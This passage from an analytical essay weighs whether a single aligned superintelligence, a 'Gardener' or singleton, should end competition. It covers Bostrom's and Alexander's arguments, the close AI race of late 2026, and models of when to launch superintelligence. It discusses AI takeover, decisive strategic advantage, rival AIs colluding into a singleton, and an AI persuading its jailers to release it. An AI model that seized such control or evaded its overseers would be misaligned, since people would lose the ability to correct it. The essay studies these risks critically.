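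Companies don't try very hard to survive either. According to Stross, a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017, mostly because companies buy one another. Boards often welcome a takeover if the price is good. An industry is harder to stop than a company, and cigarettes stay on sale however many tobacco firms merge.

### What prices do

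The comparison leaves out what markets are good at. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek starts from the fact that nobody has all the information needed to run an economy. It is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns temporary local details, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship.

Suppose a large tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else. That raises demand for the substitutes, their prices rise too, and people who have never heard of the mine start to economise on them. They would do the same if tin had become scarce because of a new use for it. Thousands of people adjust in the right direction without anyone giving an order. In Hayek's account, the market is a way for people with different purposes and plans to pass on information, rather than a machine pursuing an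 overall plan.

Profit often shows that someone has done something useful. A baker who makes a loaf for $2 and sells it for $3 has turned flour and labour into something a customer values more. Hayek defends even traders others regard as slightly dishonest, such as a shipper who earns a living filling empty space on cargo ships. But profit shows usefulness only if buyers know what they are getting and prices include all the costs, which prices on the fish farmers' lake did not. Prices also don't reflect the wishes of people without money, so a rich family's swimming pool can come before a poor village's drinking water. Farrell notes that Hayek accepted that markets are incapable of justice, and did not want anyone to make them pursue it.

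Laws can change what is profitable, as a fine would on the lake, without anyone first having to change the owners' characters. A paperclip maximiser would be much harder to correct, because it would treat a fine as one more obstacle to making paperclips. The weakness of the legal remedy is that companies influence the law. Wei's *The singularity already happened* quotes the blog Quiet Babylon, which credits profit-seeking firms with adding a lot of value to the world but warns that they sometimes harm people and are very good at getting their own needs met.

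### AI as another kind of market

Stross thinks companies are like AI. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that AI is like a market. A price condenses a great deal of knowledge about supply and demand into one number, much as a language model condenses a huge body of human writing into something that can answer questions about it. Both lose details that can matter. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building.

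The article concludes that neither language models nor markets are agents, and that people treat both as characters because stories are easier to think about than statistics. This conclusion contradicts Stross's warning, because neither can pursue the wrong aims if it has none.

That conclusion has not held up well. The article argued that larger models would not become agents, but by December 2026 companies were selling AI agents that could often finish a day's skilled programming on their own. Philosophers can still dispute whether such a system really wants anything, but unlike a price, it makes plans and carries them out. The article's historical account has held up better. Markets became safer because people fought for institutions such as deposit insurance and financial regulators, and the authors expect that making AI safer will be no easier.

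### Those who welcome the likeness

The British philosopher Nick Land regards capital as an artificial intelligence alien to humanity, and celebrates it. In a 2017 essay reproduced by the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017), he writes that capital revolutionises itself more thoroughly than any outside revolution could. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams called in 2013 for a left-wing "accelerationism" that would speed up technology and leave capitalism behind. Land dismisses this distinction between technology and capitalism as artificial.

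Many AI safety researchers believe that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, but Land disagrees. He expects intelligence to end up as its own goal, because an AI devoted to making itself more intelligent would outcompete one held back by human values. Alexander's story of the rats describes the same process, but Land sides with the winners. Yet winning does not prove worth, and we have no reason to admire the rats for giving up art. Land's prediction may also be wrong. Immune systems often stop the fastest-growing cells from taking over a body, and a strong enough authority might similarly restrain competing machines.

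*The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article, finds that Land's philosophy captures real trends in capitalism but contains contradictions that cast doubt on his claim that capital breaks away from human beings. For now, capital depends on human customers and on courts that enforce its contracts.

The effective accelerationists, an online movement that formed around 2022, want to develop AI as fast as possible and trust markets to do it. Their best-known ally, the investor Marc Andreessen, wrote in a 2023 essay for the venture capital firm a16z that AI is quite possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created. Later that year he borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets, but insisted that the machine serves people, which Land does not promise. Andreessen therefore needs a reason to think that people will still benefit once the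 machine no longer needs their work, which Alexander doubts.

### What follows from the likeness

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), Alexander replies to Chiang and accepts that companies and future superintelligences are both "non-human optimizers". His example is Facebook, where every employee knows that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to do anything about it. He rejects the inference that AI is therefore no threat. By his analogy, a fusion power plant would work much like a star, but that is no reason to think nobody will ever build one.

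Psychoanalysing the people who fear a danger doesn't refute the danger either. Film stars campaign against global warming, and the planet is warming regardless of Hollywood's many scandals. Alexander adds that the fear of superintelligence came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky before any billionaire took it up.

Some readers felt that Alexander had missed the point, since Chiang was writing about capitalism. But Chiang also doubts that the threat from AI is real, and suggests that a truly intelligent machine would see that covering the Earth in strawberries was a bad idea. One reader replied that people know evolution selected them for leaving descendants, yet this doesn't make them want as many children as possible. An AI might likewise understand what its makers had intended and not care. Chiang's own example supports this reply, because the companies in it do harm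 even though the people running them have plenty of insight.

Humanity's survival alongside companies is weak evidence that it would survive a superintelligence, because rivals, governments and employees, all about as clever as the people in charge, kept the companies in check. Arbital also objects to calling companies "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

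Companies show that a system can pursue a measure that few of the people inside it value for its own sake, so an AI built by well-meaning people could still turn out badly. But they don't show whether a machine would run the world better or worse than markets do, and the two could fail for opposite reasons. The fish farmers ruined their lake because nobody controlled all of it, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goal would be dangerous because it controlled everything.

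## The argument for one aligned superintelligence that ends the competition

Alexander wants somebody to build a machine with exactly that much control, provided it shares human values. The software engineer Sean Goedecke counts Alexander's essay, *Meditations on Moloch*, among this century's most influential pieces of writing for AI researchers. But the essay states its conclusion in a few stirring paragraphs and leaves several premises undefended. Many of the arguments for those premises come from Bostrom.

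### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as having a decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and who gets which territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

The definition covers much more than dictators. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a human mind that enters a computer, enhances itself and takes over. Even a moral code could be a singleton, for example one that told its followers to favour one another over everyone else. Once enough people followed it, the rest would join out of self-interest, and nobody would need to be in charge. A singleton doesn't have to run people's lives either. A machine could enforce a few background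 rules almost unnoticed while people traded, argued and voted as before.

Any singleton can solve coordination problems for the whole world. Bostrom mentions arms races and a race to colonise space in which, according to a model of Hanson's, rival colonists would burn up shared resources. The problem closest to Alexander's rats is evolution. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worries that minds that spend time on what makes life worth living could lose out to minds that care only about multiplying.

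A group can lose this competition even if it grows only slightly more slowly than its rivals. Suppose two equally rich groups earn 5 per cent a year on their wealth. The workaholics reinvest everything, while the art lovers spend a tenth of their earnings on art, so their wealth grows by only 4.5 per cent. After 1,000 years the workaholics are about 118 times as rich. Bostrom's remedy is to change what evolution rewards. Here, a 10 per cent tax on the workaholics' earnings would let both groups grow at the same rate for ever, but only if nobody could escape the tax. A single untaxed group would eventually become far richer than all the others, so the remedy has to be global.

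### The argument step by step

Put together, Alexander's and Bostrom's ideas make this argument:

1. In the long run, competition destroys everything people value that costs a competitor some advantage.
2. Only a power above all the competitors can stop this.
3. No human institution can be that power.
4. A superintelligence could gain a large enough lead over everyone else to become that power.
5. People could give it human values.
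6. Therefore, building such a superintelligence is the best hope of keeping what people value.

Bostrom makes a weaker claim about competition than Alexander, who expects it to destroy everything we value. Bostrom says only that there is no firm reason to expect evolution always to push in desirable directions. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's stronger claim depends on open questions, such as how much of an advantage a competitor gains by giving up goodness. Honest traders, for instance, can spend less on lawyers and guards. Carlsmith also notices that Alexander hedges, because his essay ends by praising Elua, a god of love and art from a series of fantasy novels, whose enemies keep having unfortunate accidents. If good things have some strength of their own, they might survive without a Gardener.

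### A ruler or only rules

Even if Alexander is right about competition, the world may not need a ruler. The fish farmers needed one rule, a way to catch cheats and a $300 fine. Alexander also imagines a country with no ruler where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who stops or who refuses to join in the killing. Every citizen hates the system, but it lasts because they all expect the others to enforce it. Alexander uses the story to show how a terrible arrangement can survive, but the same mechanism could protect a good rule. It closely resembles Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code.

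To explain why he wants rules that cover everybody, Alexander describes a single well-run society that bans dangerous research and controls business. Its neighbours do neither, so it has to cope with their diseases, armies and cheaper goods. It can spend more and more on its defences, copy its neighbours or collapse. This is a good argument for worldwide rules against a few dangerous activities, but it doesn't show that anyone should decide how everything else is done.

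Defenders of the Gardener can reply that the difference is smaller than it looks. A ban on dangerous machines is useless unless the enforcer can overpower the strongest offender, and anything that strong could do much more than enforce a ban. Yudkowsky thinks someone may have to use AI to stop everybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example of the power required is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he doesn't recommend doing so. In response, Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do.

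The reply is strongest if a single body holds the power. If several governments each controlled part of the machinery, they could enforce a ban together, and none could rule alone. But they would have to keep cooperating, and Alexander doubts that people can do that or that any agreement between them could bind a superintelligence.

Bostrom is more open to a human solution. He sees a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations, and thinks some kind of singleton will more likely than not form eventually. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, so another catastrophe might speed up the trend. But the United Nations has existed since 1945 and still cannot disarm a nuclear power. If superintelligence arrives within a decade or two, a world republic probably won't be ready in time. That is the best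 reason to think only a machine could end the competition, but it is an equally good reason to delay building one.

### How close the rival developers are

Alexander's plan needs one AI to pull so far ahead that nobody can challenge it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for complete world domination. Alexander expects the lead to come from a feedback loop in which machines cleverer than people design still cleverer machines. The loop might run so fast that the first AI to enter it would leave the rest of civilisation far behind. If several competing AIs entered the loop at once, Alexander thinks humanity would be doomed.

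*Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the premise that such an advantage is possible needs its own defence. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. That comparison should make readers more doubtful, because the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world.

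In late 2026 no developer had anything like a decisive lead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index, on which Anthropic led OpenAI by one point on 27 October. Google then took the lead and Anthropic took it back (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). By 17 November OpenAI had moved into second place (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

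| Developer | Best score on 27 October 2026 | Best score on 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 57 | 62 |
| Google | 50 | 60 |

OpenAI's best score had risen by five points since September. At that rate, it would take a little over a month to make up its three-point deficit. The gap may be even smaller, because Anthropic's model reached 65 only at its most expensive setting. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models tie at 62 at a more reasonable setting.

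The leader also varies by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee found that on a separate index by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's model was ahead overall and in mathematics but behind Anthropic's in programming.

Chinese developers are close too. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports Stanford University's finding that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Models that anyone can download are further behind. *How far behind are open models?* put them roughly eight to ten months behind the best closed models on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

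Published scores can't measure what companies keep to themselves. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved, and that the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox. A company could have a secret lead of several months, but it would struggle to hide one big enough to defeat every government.

In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress is gradual. He also sets out the natural objection to Alexander's plan, which is that sudden leaps in technology are rare, rival projects trade with and steal from one another, and coalitions form against whoever is in front.

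A short lead can matter more as progress speeds up. Suppose two developers follow the same path and one is six weeks ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 8 per cent more capable than its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 2.6 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, 64 times. So the scores from late 2026 don't rule out a decisive lead later. But for the lead to be decisive, the rival must fail to steal or copy the leader's methods during those six weeks, and the leader must turn intelligence into factories, weapons or money, which usually takes longer than writing code.

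An economic lead might last longer than a technical one. The policy research organisation RAND modelled competing blocs that differ in how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware and capital they have. The blocs converge under some conditions, but under others the leader uses its gains to pull further ahead until the rest can never catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an article about the RAND report, warns against drawing too much comfort from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model appeared to match the best American models in January 2025. Two countries with equally good models could still have very unequal economies if one had far more chips to run them on.

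For now, the closeness of the race weakens Alexander's argument. It makes a single winner less likely and his own worst case, several superintelligences at once, more likely. It also makes trying to win dangerous, because a government that expected a rival to dominate the world within months might attack while it still could. Bostrom warned in 2005 about the risks of creating a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power. Aschenbrenner considers a tight race the most dangerous situation of all, because each side abandons caution for fear of the other.

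Rival AIs might instead agree to act together, and if the agreement held, they would be a singleton under Bostrom's definition. Nobody would then need a decisive lead, and the argument would depend on how well AIs can bargain.

### Whether the ruler escapes competition

Alexander thinks people judge monarchy too harshly. An absolute monarch has already won every competition, so no rival can force him to sacrifice what he values. Alexander admits that such a monarch may not be benevolent, and gives Caligula as an example.

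Readers of the essay objected that real monarchs never stop competing. One recommended *The Dictator's Handbook*, in which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that every ruler depends on supporters. A dictator has to satisfy far fewer people than an elected leader does, but his generals and officials can replace him if he doesn't satisfy them. Caligula's own guards, for example, killed him after less than four years in power.

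An AI ruler might escape this problem, because machines could guard it, repair it and carry out its orders. But a tyrant's need for other people also protects those people. A king who needs peasants to grow his food can't let them all starve. An AI that needed nobody would be like the plantation owner with the coffee-picking robot, and would look after people only if its own values led it to.

Those values would come from its builders, who would have investors, voters or generals to satisfy. *God Hates Singletons*, by Wolf Tivy of Palladium, cites a 2019 interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, explained that the company had capped its investors' profits because they might otherwise take too much, since OpenAI could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". (The light cone is everything that a signal sent from Earth today could ever reach.) Tivy observes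 that if an all-powerful AI's values included paying those investors, the payments would never stop. A Gardener would have to win the competition before escaping it, and by then competition would already have influenced its goals.

Human values also conflict. A Gardener that satisfied a devout monk would disappoint a gambler, and Alexander doesn't explain how it would choose. Bostrom answers that a singleton's inhabitants or their representatives could decide its goals. That would work if the machine only kept the peace, since nearly everyone wants to avoid dying in a war, but it is harder to see how it would work for a Gardener that optimises everything.

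### Whether a singleton could hold together

Tivy thinks a singleton would break up. People and states unite to overcome an opponent and divide once it is gone. A singleton has no opponents, so its parts would begin to compete with one another. They might do so even if they shared every ultimate goal, just as an army and a navy can serve the same country and still compete for funding. Tivy raises the possibility of an armed conflict between an AI's data centres on the east and west coasts of America.

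Values go out of date as well. Tivy argues that Americans in the eighteenth century had a clear idea of liberty, but its success changed the country so much that the idea became ambiguous and sometimes harmful. An AI that transformed the world would run into this problem much faster. It would have to keep revising its values, and nobody could guarantee that they would stay good.

For two decades, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, looked for a mathematical design for an AI that would provably keep its values and cooperate with copies of itself, but did not find one. Part of the difficulty comes from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that, roughly, a consistent system of reasoning that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that trusted only formal proof could not prove that its own reasoning was sound, so it would have trouble approving a successor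 that reasoned the same way.

Tivy's conclusion that a stable singleton is probably impossible goes further than the mathematics supports. The theorems limit what a system can prove about itself, but reliable behaviour doesn't always require proof. Airliners very rarely crash, for example, though nobody has proved that they can't. Two copies of a program can also check each other in a way that two generals can't, by inspecting each other's code. Even a singleton that eventually broke up would have prevented a great many wars if it had lasted ten thousand years.

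If Tivy is right, though, the hopeful argument fails, because the Gardener would only move the competition inside itself. Tivy thinks that if anyone builds AI with general human-level abilities, humanity will eventually die out. He would slow AI down to make the change less abrupt, but he also suggests that the process that created humanity may be good and that people should accept its outcome. This view is close to Land's admiration for whatever wins.

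### The risk of tyranny

Alexander presents politics as a tradeoff. A central authority can coordinate everything but may turn out to be Stalin, while people without one are stuck in every multipolar trap. He calls this a really hard problem, but ends the essay in favour of central authority. Carlsmith concludes that Alexander "will risk Stalin, at least substantially".

Carlsmith traces the Gardener to a wish for control. People who trust neither nature nor markets nor other minds will want to run everything themselves, or have someone who shares their values run it. A paperclip maximiser seeks control to make paperclips. On this view, its only fault is its goal, and there would be nothing wrong with seizing the universe for a better purpose.

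Carlsmith thinks this misses a lesson of the twentieth century. People are suspicious of anyone who seeks unlimited power, even for good ends, and they have built checks and balances, individual rights and open societies partly because of what such people did. In Alexander's defence, Carlsmith adds that accepting power that comes legitimately and at no moral cost is very different from trying to become a dictator. Alexander writes that he wouldn't object if someone offered him the universe, but he doesn't expect an offer and wants it to go to humans, or to something that respects them.

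A bad singleton would be harder to escape than a bad government. A badly run country today has neighbours that may overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or inspire its reformers. As Bostrom points out, a whole civilisation under one bad ruler would have no such help, and surveillance might make the ruler's position permanent. A bad singleton would also have no reason to preserve a variety of societies inside itself, a precaution Bostrom suggests a good one could take.

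The anarchist writer William Gillis thinks the search for control is itself dangerous. A technique that permanently fixed an AI's values could also be used on people. Gillis imagines jailers with minds altered so that no argument, however good, could persuade them to let an AI out. A world state with enough surveillance to stop secret research would have nothing to check it, and could go on oppressing people long after anyone benefited.

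Gillis would prefer a world too unruly to conquer, where people share discoveries quickly, punish secrecy and leave no large concentrations of power for an AI to capture. Resisters can choose where to attack a ruler, who has to defend everything. Gillis also doubts that a superintelligent Stalin could plan well enough to satisfy billions of complicated people, which is close to Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered among many people.

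But attackers who want to kill everyone can choose their targets too. If a small group could make a deadly virus at home, spreading power widely would also spread the means of causing a catastrophe. Bostrom calls a world "vulnerable" if some technology makes disaster almost certain there without much stronger policing. Nobody knows whether our world is vulnerable in this sense. Gillis's plan also needs some policing, since people must detect and punish secret projects everywhere without a government to do it.

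Alexander's best reply to all these critics is that someone is going to build a superintelligence anyway. If one machine will rule the world, he argues, it should be one that cares about people, and refusing to build it would only let a worse one rule instead. This argument is convincing if there is going to be a single winner, but much less so if several developers are only weeks apart. A company could also use the same reasoning to excuse almost any attempt to take power first.

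The odds needed to justify trying to build a Gardener depend on the alternatives. Suppose a world under a good Gardener has a value of 1, a world that carries on without any Gardener has a value of *w*, and a world under a bad one has a value of −*b*. If an attempt produces a good Gardener with probability *p* and a bad one otherwise, it is worth making only if *p* − (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *w*, which means *p* must be greater than (*w* + *b*) / (1 + *b*).

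| Without a Gardener, people keep | A bad Gardener is | Chance of a good one must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*w* = 0) | As bad as losing everything (*b* = 0) | 0% |
| 30% of the value (*w* = 0.3) | As bad as losing everything (*b* = 0) | 30% |
| Nothing (*w* = 0) | As bad as a good one is good (*b* = 1) | 50% |
| 30% of the value (*w* = 0.3) | As bad as a good one is good (*b* = 1) | 65% |

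Alexander's conclusion is most persuasive in the top row, where people have nothing to lose, so any chance is worth taking. Someone who thinks enforceable rules could save half of what a Gardener would, and who fears a tyrant as much as they would welcome a Gardener, should want more than a 75 per cent chance of success before taking the risk.

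## Whether building AI sooner lowers the total risk of extinction

Whether building a superintelligence is worth the risk depends partly on how long humanity would last without one. Some people see AI as a way to escape the dangers of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. A small chance of disaster each year becomes a large one over centuries, so if an aligned superintelligence could end the danger, each year of delay would prolong humanity's exposure. On this argument, building a superintelligence could be safer than not building it, even though it might kill everyone.

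The argument compares two kinds of danger. Background risk is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI, and it adds up for as long as people wait to build superintelligence. Transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe from creating superintelligence. Bostrom calls these state risk and step risk in his 2014 book. A family living below a cracked dam faces a background risk every night they stay. If they drive out along a flooded road, they face a transition risk once, and they are safe if they get through. Waiting for the road to drain makes the drive safer but means more nights below the dam.

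### What a delay costs

Suppose that launching a superintelligence today has a probability *a* of causing catastrophe, and that background risk is *s* a year. If people launch now, humanity survives with probability 1 − *a*. If they wait *d* years and use the time to reduce transition risk to *a′*, the probability is:

(1 − *s*)^*d* × (1 − *a′*)

The first part of the formula is the chance that humanity survives until AI is launched, and the second is the chance that it survives the launch itself. The formula assumes that a successful launch permanently ends background risk.

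As an illustration, suppose transition risk is 10 per cent today and would be 7 per cent after 20 years of safety research. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 91.2 per cent chance of surviving if people wait and 90 per cent if they don't, so waiting is slightly better. With a background risk of 0.5 per cent a year, waiting lowers the chance to 84.1 per cent. The two choices are equally good at about 0.16 per cent a year. The table gives the chance of survival under other assumptions, which are also invented.

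| Transition risk now and after 20 years | Launch now | Wait, with background risk of 0.01% a year | Wait, with 0.1% a year | Wait, with 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, then 9% | 90% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 82.3% |
| 10%, then 7% | 90% | 92.8% | 91.2% | 84.1% |
| 10%, then 5% | 90% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 85.9% |
| 50%, then 35% | 50% | 64.9% | 63.7% | 58.8% |

In the right-hand column, waiting is worse even if research halves a transition risk of 10 per cent. But if that risk starts at 50 per cent, waiting is better in every column, even though research reduces it by the same proportion as in the second row.

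Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calculates when to launch AGI. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than that year's background risk, *s*. If the transition risk (the chance that the launch fails) shrinks by a steady fraction *g* each year, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about *s* / (*s* + *g*). That is about 1 per cent if the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the transition risk shrinks by a tenth each year.

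Competitors have reason to launch earlier than this. A government cares about its own survival, and its enemies may be far more likely to destroy it than to destroy humanity. If it puts the risk of being destroyed by them at 1 per cent a year, then by the same formula it should launch once transition risk falls to about 9 per cent. Binder concludes that spreading a new safety technique could therefore make the world more dangerous. If the technique cut transition risk from 15 per cent to 8 per cent, the government would launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

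### How little anyone knows about the numbers

Estimates of background risk differ by a factor of about 30. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes its figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, the same from climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Adding a few similar dangers brings the total to only about 0.003 per cent a year. If there were no other threats, humanity could spend 1,000 years on safety research and lose very little.

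Ord was far more worried about technologies still to come, especially engineered diseases, whose risk he put at 1 in 30. These and other future dangers add about 8 per cent a century, or a little over 0.08 per cent a year. So the case for hurrying depends mostly on threats that don't fully exist yet, and we have no record to estimate them from.

The economist Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction in his 2006 review of climate policy. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks this was at least ten times too high. The essay adds that a nuclear war could kill most people and end civilisation but would probably leave survivors, whose descendants might continue for a very long time.

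Transition risk is even harder to estimate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. If so, a year's delay removes roughly ten times as much risk as it adds, even counting the risk from Ord's future technologies. But if research has stalled, a delay doesn't reduce transition risk.

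The two risks are also linked. If companies held back superintelligence but kept selling better and better models that could help with dangerous biological research, background risk would probably rise during the wait.

### Bostrom's case for risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligent AI on a person-affecting view, which here means that only the people alive today matter. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but it is no worse because later generations would never be born. Bostrom does not present this as the whole of ethics, and leaves future generations for another paper.

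About 170,000 people die every day, and these ordinary deaths now count against waiting. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the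 limit would be 33 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while research makes the launch safer. It resembles Binder's, except that an individual's chance of dying, 2.5 per cent a year, takes the place of humanity's background risk. The best time to wait, in years, is:

*t* = (1 / *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is transition risk today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ is the present death rate and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. If the result is negative, people should launch immediately. The table shows the results when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. For comparison, the last column applies Binder's rule with a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year.

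| Transition risk today | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 42 years |

Someone who cares only about people alive today should launch AI once transition risk falls to about 19 per cent, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait until it falls to about 1 per cent. Even if they agree on every fact about AI, their preferred launch dates can differ by decades.

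People should wait longest to launch AI when safety research moves at a moderate speed. Very fast research soon removes the danger, so nobody has to wait long. When research is very slow, people die during the wait and the launch becomes hardly any safer, so people should usually launch early. But if transition risk is 99 per cent and research achieves nothing, they should never launch.

Bostrom also considers that life after a successful launch might be twice as good, which favours haste, and that most people dislike gambling with their lives, which favours caution. When he includes both and discounts future years by 3 per cent a year, the wait rises from eight months to about 13 if transition risk is 20 per cent. If the risk is 50 per cent, the wait falls from about nine years to about eight.

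A more detailed version of Bostrom's model assumes that researchers learn fastest once the finished system exists and they can test it before release. It assumes they remove risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months and 25 per cent for the next year, then much more slowly. If transition risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause before release lasts between about 4 and 16 months in seven of his eight scenarios. He advises developing the system quickly and then pausing just before releasing it.

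Competition could easily prevent that pause. In late 2026 the leading developer was perhaps a month ahead, so stopping for even four months would probably let a rival overtake it. Bostrom accepts that a leader's pause ends when a competitor catches up, and warns that a government-imposed pause might last too long or drive the work into secret.

### Now, later or never

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected most strongly to its omission of future generations. One argued that, by the same reasoning, our ancestors should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago. Others replied that a count of life-years misses some of the wishes of living people, who may want grandchildren, for example, or simply not want the world to end.

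Bostrom answered that it is worth working out what one moral view implies, even if that view is only part of the truth. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. That is true, but a government can spend less on future people and still care whether there are any.

Bostrom's short waits become much longer if people have even a modest concern for those born later. One reader rebuilt his model and supposed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for everyone born later. If transition risk started at 20 per cent, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

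In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call "now or never" a false choice. They expect a rushed superintelligence to kill the people it was built to save. If it is delayed, doctors can keep looking for cures with the help of AI designed for a single task, and people who die can have their brains preserved in the hope of being revived later. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

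This is a good reply to anyone who quotes the 97 per cent figure as a reason to launch now. It is less effective against Bostrom's later models, which include the option of delaying the launch. When transition risk is 95 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year, those models also favour a delay of more than ten years. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how dangerous the launch would be and how much medicine could achieve without it.

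Bostrom's main models hold death rates constant until launch, although he also tests what happens if they fall. In one case, the system already exists, the transition risk is 50 per cent, and other medical advances then cut death rates as far as he expects superintelligence to. The best pause grows from about 16 months to more than six years, or nearly 15 years if people also care more about the distant future. But as one reader complained, Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such advances are, so it is hard to know which figure to use.

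If brain preservation worked, it would further reduce the harm of delaying AI, because people who died during the delay might later be revived. Nobody has yet revived a preserved human brain, and Bostrom observes that very few people have signed up for preservation.

### Whether the danger would really end

Building AI sooner to escape other dangers is only worthwhile if the world afterwards is much safer. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall to a very low level and stay there. One is that humanity will grow wiser, but according to Harris's summary of Thorstad's work, nobody has turned this hope into a precise argument. Another is that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad finds this more persuasive, but replies that the worst dangers seem to come from new technology and that more spending might not contain them. A third is that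 humanity will settle other planets, which would protect it from an asteroid but less well from bioterrorism or a hostile AI.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself will make the world safe. One reader of Harris complained that this possibility is the main reason many people expect the danger to pass, while another replied that the idea is badly unproven. Thorstad's argument doesn't refute the exit strategy, but it removes the other reasons for expecting a safe future, so supporters of the strategy have to show that superintelligence would make the future safe.

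If superintelligence left background risk unchanged, delaying the launch would add no risk, because people would face the same yearly danger before and after it. They should then wait for as long as research kept making the launch safer. Waiting can also be safer if superintelligence would only partly reduce background risk. In the earlier example, 20 years of research cuts transition risk from 10 to 7 per cent. If background risk is 0.3 per cent a year and a successful launch would end it, people should launch now. If a successful launch would only halve background risk, they should wait, though waiting would be only very slightly safer.

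The protection would probably be incomplete. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligence is that it gives people power and makes destructive technologies easier to build, whether or not it escapes control. An AI that obeyed its users might help one of them design a virus. To prevent that everywhere, somebody would need authority over what everyone does with AI, which would again mean an aligned singleton. The risk of launching, *a*, should therefore include the chance of creating a permanent tyranny.

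### Technical problems and conflicts of interest

How much background risk an AI could remove depends on why the danger exists. Some dangers are technical problems, which nobody knows how to solve but almost everyone would be glad to see solved. Others are conflicts of interest, in which people may know a good solution but some of them would lose by accepting it.

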